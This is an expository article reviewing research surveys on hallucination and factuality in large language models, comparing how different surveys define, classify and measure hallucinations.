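# Surveys of hallucination and factuality research in large language models

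## Hallucination, its surveys and the terms they use

In research on language models, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. Examples include an invented dissertation title and a summary that changes a date from its source article. Since 2022, several long literature surveys have tried to define which outputs count as hallucinations, explain what causes them, and describe how to detect and reduce them. Other researchers have taken much of their vocabulary from these surveys.

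Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report a small test that shows why the vocabulary is hard to settle. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

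All three dates are false, so the replies are unfactual. They are also unfaithful to the prompt, because the instruction was to give a date only if it was known, and these were guesses. In its older sense, faithfulness is judged against a supplied document. If the user had pasted in a short biography with the right birthday, the reply "15 June" would be unfaithful because it contradicts that text. If the biography had misprinted the date as 15 June, the same reply would be faithful to the text but still false.

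One could also call the replies dishonest. Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true, so judging it requires comparing the replies with the model's own state. Three different answers to one question cannot all report a single belief, and none of the replies expressed doubt, though the format left little room for it short of declining to answer. Calling them dishonest does assume that the model had a belief to misreport. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, separates hallucination from human misinformation on roughly this ground. Research on human misinformation points to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, whereas a model predicts the next likely word. A model can also be honest and wrong. If every page in its training data had given the same mistaken birthday, it would presumably have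 repeated that date each time, and it would be strange to call that dishonest.

### Training, parametric knowledge and retrieval

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It acquires grammar, some reasoning ability and many facts at this stage. A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can later produce from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer by training on carefully prepared pairs of instructions and responses.

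The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. The score reflects what people preferred, so it matches the truth only as far as those people could recognize it.

Parametric knowledge has gaps and goes out of date. Many systems therefore add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or a document collection and puts what it finds in the prompt for the model to answer from. Retrieval often makes answers more accurate, but it also introduces a new kind of error, in which the model misreports the retrieved text. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a retrieved passage puts the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central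 Africa, but the model's summary puts it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

### Source, faithfulness and factuality

Researchers use "source" to mean the material that a model should stick to. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that the source depends on the task. In summarization it is the article. In data-to-text generation it is non-linguistic data, such as the score table of a basketball game, and in dialogue it is the conversation so far, sometimes with background sentences. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with the source and truthful to it, and factuality as being based on fact.

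That definition of factuality does not specify what counts as a fact. Maynez and colleagues, who studied summarization in 2020, meant facts about the world. Dong and colleagues meant whatever the source contained, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues reviewed both usages and adopted the one used by Maynez and colleagues.

Ji and colleagues' survey counts some true statements as hallucinations. In one example, a news article about COVID-19 vaccines mentions that clinical trials have begun, and the model's summary adds that China has already started trials. The article neither supports nor contradicts this addition, so Ji and colleagues class it as an "extrinsic" hallucination, even if it is true. They concede that true additions of this sort can make a text more informative. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary says the first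 Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 when the source says 2019.

Question answering fits this scheme badly. In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for it, and most of the work they read treated world knowledge as the source. With world knowledge as the source, "unfaithful" and "unfactual" mean the same thing. Many of the questions people now ask chatbots are of this kind, with no document attached.

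A model that is unsure can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Abstention was the right reply to the birthday question, but it is not always welcome. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults of language models that it distinguishes from hallucination. One is "under-informativeness", illustrated by a model that replies "Sorry, I don't know" when a user asks about the most popular task in language processing in 2022. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it is useless.

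Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% will be correct. The rest will be false, and if the model states them without qualification, they are hallucinations by almost any definition. Good calibration therefore does not prevent hallucination by itself, but it lets a developer set a confidence level below which the model should abstain.

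### Where the word came from

"Hallucination" was at first a positive, or at least neutral, term in computing. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, trace it to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on raising the resolution of images. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) A program that enlarges a blurred picture has to invent pixels that the camera never recorded, and this was intended. Work on "face hallucination" followed. Ji and colleagues note that computer vision researchers later also used the word for mistakes, such as when a captioning system mentions an object that is not in the picture.

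Narayanan Venkit and colleagues credit the first use of "hallucination" for language models to Andrej Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Karpathy showed a recurrent network, then the standard way of generating text, producing realistic web addresses that did not exist. He described the network as hallucinating them.

Researchers in summarization and translation then adopted the word, and each group defined it to suit its own task. Maynez and colleagues introduced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in summaries. Most machine translation researchers reserved the word for output completely disconnected from the source sentence, a far more drastic failure than a wrong date. According to Ji and colleagues, each survey before 2022 covered only a single task.

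ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the word "hallucination" to the public and changed what most people meant by it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the newer sense as inaccuracies and factual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also judge that the definition has expanded considerably, and attribute this to the versatility of large language models. The volume of research grew at the same time. In *Literature Review of AI Hallucination Research Since the Advent of ChatGPT*, Park and Lee collected 654 computer science papers with "hallucination" in the abstract that were posted to the preprint server arXiv between December 2022 and January 2024, an average of more than 45 a month.

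Some researchers object to the term "hallucination". Ji and colleagues defend the comparison with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text, they argue, similarly seems grounded in a context that may not exist. Huang and colleagues call the resemblance loose, and Kalai and colleagues write that the error "differs fundamentally" from the human experience. Some authors prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication", but neither has replaced "hallucination" in the titles of surveys.

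### The surveys and their dates

Ji and colleagues wrote the first of these surveys to cover the main text-generation tasks. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each published a survey focused on large language models in autumn 2023. Other surveys are narrower. Tonmoy and colleagues covered mitigation, Cunxiang Wang and Yuxia Wang led separate surveys of factuality, and Siheng Li and colleagues surveyed honesty. More recent broad surveys include *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026).

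| Survey | Date and venue | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 2022; *ACM Computing Surveys*, March 2023 | Five text-generation tasks, plus tasks that combine images and text |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2023; *Computational Linguistics*, December 2025 | Large language models, chiefly conflicts with world facts |
| Cunxiang Wang and colleagues | 2023 | Factuality |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2023; *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* | Types, causes, detection and mitigation in large language models; limits of RAG |
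| Tonmoy and colleagues | 2024 | Mitigation, with more than 32 techniques |
| Yuxia Wang and colleagues | 2024 | Factuality |
| Siheng Li and colleagues | 2024 | Honesty |
| Alansari and Luqman | October 2025 | Causes, detection and mitigation, including reasoning-based methods and languages with little training data |
| Lamba and colleagues | August 2026 | Causes, detection, mitigation and prevention by stage of development; suitability of benchmarks |

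The manuscript of the survey by Ji and colleagues dates from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but the journal version came out afterwards, in March 2023. A reader who goes by the year of publication could mistake the survey for a response to chatbots. Its introduction mentions GPT-3, but Huang and colleagues describe it as a survey of earlier pre-trained models that leaves out large language models.

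The gap is longer for *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. Yue Zhang posted the first version on 3 September 2023 and a second three weeks later. The journal received the manuscript on 4 September 2024, accepted it on 12 June 2025 and published it in the December 2025 issue. Of the 21 months between the first posting and acceptance, 12 passed before submission and peer review took about nine.

The survey changed between its 2023 preprint and the printed article, which describes a test of LLaMA 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. The public preprint stayed at its September 2023 version until September 2025. Anyone who cited the preprint in those two years was citing a text from ChatGPT's first year, written before companies began selling reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

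A new survey also has to be justified, usually with a table comparing it to earlier ones. Alansari and Luqman score eleven earlier surveys on eight features; only their own has all eight, and no other has more than five. Lamba and colleagues score ten earlier surveys on thirteen aspects, credit their own with all thirteen, and credit no other with more than six. Both teams chose the features themselves, so the scores reflect how they set their work apart more than they measure quality. Some entries are also hard to accept. Lamba and colleagues mark the survey by Ji and colleagues as covering no detection at any stage, although one of its main sections reviews metrics for measuring hallucination.

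These surveys nonetheless shape the field, because few people can read several hundred papers a year. They determine which papers a newcomer will hear about (Lamba and colleagues kept 30 of 157 candidates) and supply names for the things under study. Later surveys also build on earlier ones. Huang and colleagues call the work of Ji and colleagues foundational and present their own taxonomy, which sorts hallucinations into named types, as a refinement of it. Alansari and Luqman expanded a classification of mitigation methods drawn from earlier work, including the surveys by Tonmoy and by Huang.

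Researchers also cite surveys in place of the original papers. Kalai and colleagues, for example, cite two surveys, one of them by Ji and colleagues, for the many other methods that reduce hallucination. This common practice saves space, but it makes readers depend on the survey's wording and on how carefully others repeat it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who study the loose use of the term, cite Ji and colleagues for a definition of hallucination as references to non-existent objects or statements that lack supporting examples in the training data. But the general definition that Ji and colleagues gave in 2022 is based on the source supplied to the model and does not mention training data.

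## The main taxonomies of 2022 and 2023

The surveys by Ji and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues all sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with: a document, an instruction, the model's own earlier words or facts about the world. They draw the lines between categories in different places, so the same sentence can get a different label from one survey to the next. The oldest pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", had already changed meaning by the time Ji and colleagues used it.

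### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

That pair comes from news summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to examine five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Four came from neural networks, and the fifth was the journalist's introductory sentence. The annotators marked all words that the article did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations.

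The annotators also recorded where the unsupported material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses words or ideas from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in it. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and will probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A network's summary mentions "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that Khan had held the office. Another network called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", and "Nigel" is extrinsic. A third network gave the year of the election as "2016", which is correct but also extrinsic, because the article does not mention the year.

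Ji and colleagues keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but define them by whether the output contradicts the source or goes beyond it. An earlier survey, *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), had already made this change. It describes intrinsic errors as "contradicted" by the source and extrinsic errors as "neutral" to it, and credits Maynez and colleagues with the term "intrinsic hallucination" without mentioning that their definition differs.

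The two definitions usually agree, but they classify some errors differently. Ji and colleagues classify an Ebola summary as intrinsic because it contradicts the source by changing the year of the vaccine's approval from 2019 to 2021. Under the test of Maynez and colleagues, this error would be extrinsic because "2021", like "Nigel", does not come from the source, where the only years are 2014 and 2019. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' test because its material comes from the article. It is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition because the article does not say whether Khan was ever mayor, and so does not contradict the phrase.

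Both definitions stayed in use. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) still classifies errors by whether the words come from the source, and also by whether the error is in a noun phrase or a predicate. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) likewise defines intrinsic errors as misinterpretations of the source. Rates of intrinsic errors from these papers are therefore not strictly comparable with rates that use Ji and colleagues' definition.

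For machine translation, Ji and colleagues needed a further category, "detached". In their example, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls is translated as an English sentence beginning "Blood alone moves the wheel". This translation fits Maynez and colleagues' earlier description of extrinsic hallucinations as text that ignores the source material altogether. It fits less well in Ji and colleagues' own extrinsic category, which they illustrate with plausible additions, such as a summary saying that China has begun vaccine trials.

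### True additions

The two papers agree that an extrinsic hallucination can be true and even useful. Ji and colleagues report, however, that most researchers treat such additions with caution because nobody can check them against the source. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, considered hallucinations acceptable in a summary if they improve it and the summary remains factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge.

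Their data show why they wanted this exception. By their definition, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% for the best of the four networks, a pre-trained model called BERTS2S. Most of the journalists' hallucinations were extrinsic, because each summary was the article's opening sentence, and journalists often put facts there that they do not repeat later. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were true and did not fact-check them. The definition clearly does not measure error, since it counts most opening sentences by professional journalists as hallucinated.

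Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the networks' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But the annotators judged each summary as a whole, and a summary counted as factual only if all three agreed. A correct "2016" would have counted as erroneous if the same sentence misspelled a politician's name, so the share of additions that were themselves false was probably somewhat lower.

Other annotation schemes split the category. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) had annotators search the internet for each addition and record whether it was accurate, once accurate but now outdated, or impossible to verify. *CLIFF* (2021), a paper on training summarizers to be more faithful, had already separated correct additions, which it called "world knowledge", from extrinsic errors. The summarization model tended to give a low probability to the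 first token of a name or number in an extrinsic error, and often gave a higher one when the addition was correct. Ji and colleagues' extrinsic category therefore combines two kinds of text that differ in their value to a reader and in how confidently the model produced them.

### World knowledge as the source

The pair applies only when there is a source. For question answering, Ji and colleagues treat world knowledge as the source, which is hard to reconcile with their decision, on the same page, to keep source knowledge and world knowledge separate.

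Two examples from Ji and colleagues show the difficulty of separating intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. In the first, a model calls the Dow Jones Industrial Average an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". Ji and colleagues classify this answer as intrinsic because it contradicts Wikipedia's description of an index that tracks 30 prominent companies. In the second, a model defines a Sadducee as a deceitful person, although the Sadducees were a Jewish group of the Second Temple period. Ji and colleagues classify this answer as extrinsic because the source documents do not verify it.

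The sources in both cases are Wikipedia pages, and Ji and colleagues note elsewhere that Wikipedia is only a small part of "world knowledge". The label depends on the size of the source. The claim about deceitful people is extrinsic if the source is one encyclopedia page, which doesn't support it, but presumably wrong, and so intrinsic, if the source includes every dictionary and history book. If the source is everything that people know, "intrinsic" comes to mean "false", and "extrinsic" covers only claims that nobody can settle. A passage on future metrics comes close to this usage, since it describes an intrinsic hallucination as a string that is "wrong or nonsensical" and doesn't mention a source.

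At the opposite extreme, the introduction to the same survey by Ji and colleagues counts it as hallucination when a model recites someone's real email address or telephone number from its training data. The information is accurate, but the user's input did not contain it. By that standard, almost any correct answer to a question asked without a document would also be a hallucination. Later authors tried to fix the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction by redefining "extrinsic"; *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), for instance, applies it to output with no grounding in the training data.

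### Input, context and fact

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a separate type of hallucination for each reference. Input-conflicting hallucinations deviate from what the user supplied, which may be an instruction or a text to work on. In their example, a model is asked to summarize a paragraph about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and its summary is acceptable except that it calls the friend Lucas.

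Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict something the model itself wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner starts by discussing Adam Silver, who holds the post, but a few sentences later is discussing his predecessor, Stern. Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict established knowledge about the world, as when a model names Urraca of Castile, instead of Dulce of Barcelona, as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

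In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, "context" means the model's own earlier output. Huang and colleagues' "context inconsistency" refers instead to material supplied by the user, so it corresponds to Zhang and colleagues' *input*-conflicting type. At least one later paper, *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), mixes the two meanings. It uses Zhang and colleagues' three names but explains "context-conflicting" as contradicting "the contextual information provided by the user". Under that definition, the Silver and Stern mix-up fits none of the three types, and the input-conflicting and context-conflicting types become hard to tell apart.

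Zhang and colleagues also changed their definition of fact-conflicting hallucination. Their September 2023 preprint defined it as content that is not faithful to established world knowledge. The journal version adds all content that world knowledge cannot verify, because the team wanted a clear standard that people could apply.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge an objection to counting unverifiable statements as hallucinations, which is that many researchers would not apply the term to a statement that accords with common sense. Their example is an idea for a research paper. Nobody can look up whether an untested idea is right, but it may rest on widely accepted knowledge, and the user may have asked for an untested idea. Zhang and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not always harmful, call the issue complex and invite further discussion.

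The objection seems right, and the reply concedes most of it. A proposal conflicts with no fact, so "fact-conflicting" is a poor name for it. The same rule would cover forecasts, many opinions and all fiction. If a model invents a bedtime story at a parent's request, every sentence in it is unverifiable. *HAD* (2025), which introduces a set of models for detecting hallucinations, uses a narrower rule. It defines fabrication as unverifiable information without a basis in real-world knowledge, and excludes "artistic or creative fiction". Under this definition the bedtime story is not a fabrication, but whether the research idea is one depends on how much basis in real-world knowledge is required.

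### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. It was built around particular tasks with a fixed source, so it suits large language models badly, because they do many different tasks, often in open conversation. Users also expect these models to follow instructions, and the models' hallucinations are mostly factual errors. Huang and colleagues therefore divide hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions, the material the user supplied, or the rest of the output.

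The factuality half changed between versions. In the preprint of November 2023 it had two types: factual inconsistency (Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon) and factual fabrication (unicorns roamed the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC). The revision of November 2024 splits each of them in two:

- An entity error names the wrong thing or person, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone.
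- A relation error connects real things wrongly. The example is Edison again, this time as inventor of the light bulb, which Edison improved but did not originate.
- Unverifiability covers claims that no source can substantiate, such as that the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger".
- An overclaim lacks general validity because of a subjective bias. The example has the Eiffel Tower's construction widely recognized as the start of the global green architecture movement.

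All four names appear in *The Dawn After the Dark*, an empirical study of factuality hallucination from January 2024. The study also includes two types that Huang and colleagues do not use, incompleteness and outdatedness. People who cite the four-way split as a 2023 taxonomy therefore date it slightly too early.

The faithfulness half has stayed the same. Instruction inconsistency means that the model does something other than what the user asked. For example, a model told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies in English that the capital is Paris. Huang and colleagues restrict this type to unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so safety refusals do not count. Context inconsistency means that the output contradicts the supplied material, as in their example where the output misplaces the source of the Nile. Logical inconsistency means that the output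 contradicts itself, which they find mostly in reasoning tasks.

### Mapping the schemes

The table compares the later version of each scheme. Where a survey's definition does not settle the entry, the entry follows the survey's examples.

| Kind of output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the supplied text | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency |
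| Adds something that the supplied text does not mention | Extrinsic, even if true | Input-conflicting, judging by an example | Context inconsistency, judging by an example |
| Does a different task from the one requested | No counterpart | Input-conflicting | Instruction inconsistency |
| Contradicts the model's own earlier text | Intrinsic (in the section on dialogue) | Context-conflicting | Logical inconsistency |
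| Makes a mistake in a chain of reasoning | No counterpart | No type of its own | Logical inconsistency |
| States something false, with no document supplied | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Entity error or relation error |
| States something that nobody can verify | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting, since the journal version | Unverifiability |
| Exaggerates or generalizes from a biased view | No counterpart | No type of its own | Overclaim |
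| Recites true private data from training | Hallucination, type not stated | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Leaves out part of the answer | No counterpart | "Incompleteness", which is not a hallucination | No counterpart |

The move from the old scheme to the newer ones affects the unsupported addition most, meaning output that the input neither supports nor contradicts. It is one of the two types of hallucination in Ji and colleagues' scheme. The newer surveys have no type for it, though such cases keep appearing in them. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", which the paragraphs never mentioned. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, but the answer conflicts with nothing in the input, and they do not say whether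 it is true.

Huang and colleagues similarly give, as an example of context inconsistency, a model assuming that a nurse is a woman when the user's text gives no gender. But a text that doesn't give the nurse's gender can't be inconsistent with a claim about it. The older word "extrinsic" describes both cases better. Some dataset builders have kept the distinction under other names. According to *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of datasets for hallucination detection, RAGTruth separates "conflict" from "baseless information", and ANAH separates contradictory from unverifiable statements. The distinction matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a developer may welcome a correct addition but never a contradiction.

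### Whether the types exclude each other

A single reply can contain several types of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues open their preprint with an example that contains every type in their taxonomy. A user asks for a dinner recipe, and the model offers one for lunch. It proposes fried chicken, recommends tomatoes because they are rich in calcium, and closes by wishing the user a good steak. Real outputs also mix types. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports that 58.8% of the summaries studied had extrinsic errors, 22.0% had intrinsic errors and 9.63% had both.

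This kind of overlap does little harm, because annotators can label phrases instead of whole replies. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset with types much like those of Huang and colleagues, labels phrases for this reason. If an answer contains both a wrong name and an invented source, each gets its own label.

Some errors fit both categories, which makes them harder to label. Huang and colleagues give the example of a news summary that moves the start of the conflict between Israel and Hamas from October 2023 to October 2006. They present this as a faithfulness hallucination because the article has the right date, but the summary is also false about the world, which makes it a factuality hallucination too. The same happens whenever a model contradicts a correct document. The two categories are clearly distinct only when the document is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*,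 the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. Huang and colleagues' definitions don't give either category precedence, so in practice annotators have to adopt a rule, for example checking against the document whenever there is one.

The line between entity errors and relation errors is harder to defend. Huang and colleagues' two Edison examples both have the form "Edison invented X". They could say that the telephone example has the wrong person and the light bulb example has the wrong verb, because Edison did have something to do with light bulbs. But an annotator would then have to decide which part of a false sentence to hold fixed, and Zhang and colleagues' Portuguese example shows that there may be no right answer. Urraca of Castile was Afonso II's wife, so "The mother of Afonso II was Urraca" can be made true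 by correcting either the woman or the relation.

"Unverifiable" and "false" overlap too. Huang and colleagues call the Parisian tiger claim unverifiable because the species does not exist, but that is a reason to call the claim false. Their overclaim example, that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognized as the origin of green architecture, has the same weakness, because the claim can be checked and is false.

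The four factual types overlap partly because they use different criteria. *Mycelium* separates typologies based on how a statement relates to the evidence from those based on the form an error takes. Entity and relation errors are defined by their form, whereas unverifiability depends on the evidence. A statement crediting an invented person with an invented discovery could therefore belong to both groups. Labeling form and evidence separately would remove this overlap but give annotators more work.

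Measurements of agreement suggest that trained annotators can apply the simplest scheme fairly well. After two pilot studies, Maynez and colleagues' annotators classified each word as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.67 to 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On factuality, the same annotators reached 0.88 to 0.91. In *CLIFF*, where annotators also had to mark correct world knowledge, kappa was only 0.35 on the BBC summaries and 0.45 on a second news dataset. The extra label alone does not explain the gap, because the two studies also used different procedures. These results cover only two or three labels on short news summaries, whereas Huang and colleagues have seven types for any kind of text.

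### What the types leave out

Zhang and colleagues list several faults that they do not regard as hallucinations. One is ambiguity, such as answering "The capital of a European country" when asked for the capital of France. Another is incompleteness, as when a model promises four steps for changing a tire and gives two. *The Dawn After the Dark* counts incompleteness as a type of hallucination, with the example of a request for ten book titles. Zhang and colleagues have the better case, because a short list may be a bad answer but need not contain anything false or unsupported.

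Whether bias counts as hallucination is less clear. Zhang and colleagues exclude it, giving the example of a model that describes a typical elementary school teacher as a woman. Huang and colleagues classify a nearly identical example, about a nurse, as context inconsistency. One could reconcile the two surveys, though neither makes this distinction, by noting that the nurse appears in a text supplied by the user, to which the model can be unfaithful, while the question about teachers comes with no text.

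*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a questionnaire for users, objects that hallucination categories describe how a text relates to a reference and ignore how it relates to a reader. An unsupported remark that is hedged and that the user discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. This is true of every scheme in the table, but it is a limited criticism. A label that depended on the reader's reaction would be of little use to someone annotating a dataset, and annotators could record severity separately. The schemes also don't account for how the model arrived at its answer. A correct guess that agrees with the user's input is not a hallucination in Zhang and colleagues' scheme or in Huang and colleagues'.

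### Reasoning mistakes

Logical inconsistency stretches the concept of hallucination furthest, because it can include simple arithmetic mistakes, which don't resemble an invented source or a changed date. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the equation 2x + 3 = 11. In their table, the model subtracts 3 from both sides to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and reports x = 3. Their text instead faults the model for answering x = 4, which is the correct solution.

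Read literally, the definition covers many such mistakes, because it includes any inconsistency among the steps or between the steps and the final answer. In algebra, each line constrains the next, so a wrong line nearly always contradicts the one before. In looser reasoning, a bad step can be consistent with the one before. "Paris is in France, therefore Paris is the capital of France" is a bad argument, but both statements are true, so they don't contradict each other. The type therefore includes miscalculations but excludes non sequiturs, even though non sequiturs seem to be more clearly logical errors.

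The label also depends on where the mistake falls. If the model had started with 2x = 14 and correctly concluded that x = 7, its steps would agree with each other, but the first line would not match the user's equation. This looks more like context inconsistency, unless one treats the equation as the first step of the reasoning. If the model had written no steps and just answered "x = 3", the answer could be inconsistent only with the equation or the truth.

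Counting letters raises the same problem. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024), which uses the three types of Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that gives the wrong number of t's in "Artificial Intelligence". The paper classifies this as fact-conflicting, although it also says that hallucinations differ from mere "syntax or symbol mistakes". In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, the same miscount would be a factual error if the model gave only the number, but a logical inconsistency if it first listed the letters correctly.

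The type therefore covers most mistakes in mathematics when the model shows its steps, though not every reasoning mistake. This is defensible, because a wrong step in a fluent solution is false and a student may well believe it. But a hallucination rate computed this way partly measures skill at arithmetic, and a model could lower it by getting better at algebra while inventing as many sources as before. A narrower definition would keep the type for outputs in which the model asserts something and later denies it, as with Silver and Stern, and would call the rest reasoning errors. The choice would hardly matter in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, which tests factual answers, since logical inconsistency accounts for only 1.1% of its labels, but it could determine most of the hallucination count in a collection of mathematics problems.

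## What a hallucination is measured against

Every definition of hallucination compares a model's output with a reference, but researchers disagree about whether that should be the source the user supplied, the data the model learned from, or facts about the world. For many errors, such as an invented court case, the choice makes no difference because the output conflicts with all three. It matters when the references differ, for example when the world has changed since training or when the training data repeat a common mistake.

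### The case for training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a question comes without a document, hallucination should be measured against the model's training data. The paper opens with this argument about definitions and presents a benchmark built at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung worked on both *HalluLens* and the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues.

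Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. They treat factuality separately, as whether the output is correct according to an established outside source. They object that the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues conflated the two by counting conflicts with world knowledge as hallucination. One reason they give for keeping them separate is that people can dispute what is true, whereas the training data and the prompt are fixed. Another is that the two problems need different remedies. Having a model abstain when unsure reduces fabrication but doesn't add the missing knowledge, which retrieval can supply.

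Bang and colleagues' main example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the Games were in Tokyo, from 23 July to 8 August 2021. By December 2024 this is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. But the answer agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination. If the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the true answer, "Paris", is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

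The word "conflate" overstates the disagreement. Huang and colleagues widened the definition deliberately, and both definitions cover most claims that a model invents. To illustrate the limits of a model's knowledge, Huang and colleagues describe a model that announces Michelle Obama's candidacy in the 2024 presidential election, with endorsements. The training data presumably contain no such announcement, so Bang and colleagues would also call this a hallucination. The definitions differ on answers that used to be correct, falsehoods learned in training, and true statements that the training data do not support.

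Bang and colleagues say they adapted their definition from the 2022 survey. They cite it for the idea that output should agree with whatever the model had access to, in training or in the prompt, although the survey's general definition mentions only the supplied source. The two definitions can therefore classify the same output differently. Ji and colleagues counted a real telephone number recited from training data as a hallucination, but under the definition in *HalluLens* it is not one if the question came without a document.

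### How "extrinsic" changed its meaning

Ji and colleagues defined an extrinsic hallucination as output that cannot be verified from the supplied source, whether or not it is true. Huang and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe it as output that cannot be verified from the source "or external knowledge bases". Their definition excludes many true additions, since a fact missing from the source may well be in an encyclopedia.

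Huang and colleagues explain that the available information neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. If a model adds a false claim to what the source says, and an encyclopedia refutes it, the claim would then not be extrinsic. It would not be intrinsic either, because it does not contradict the source. This has little effect on their survey, because they replace both terms with their own taxonomy in the next paragraph.

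*HalluLens* defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. The definition of intrinsic hallucination has also broadened to include statements that the input does not support, even if it does not contradict them. In 2022, a standard example of extrinsic hallucination was a summary that mentioned Chinese vaccine trials when the source article did not. Under the newer definitions, this example is intrinsic, and it is also extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data.

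*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations in two ways. The abstract describes them as "inconsistent with training data or reality", but the main text defines them by the training data alone. One of Cossio's examples, a claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, fits both definitions. The other is the Chinese vaccine trial again, this time in a summary of an article about Ebola. China did begin trials of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, so the training data of a model trained since then almost certainly mentions them. The example fits the 2022 definition but neither of Cossio's.

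Cossio also adopts a formal definition from a paper arguing that hallucination is inevitable. The definition assumes a function *f* that gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of *f* for at least one input. This measures hallucination against correctness, and the standard is stricter than in any of the surveys. Even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless the correct output is a refusal, so a proof that uses this definition does not show that a model must make false statements.

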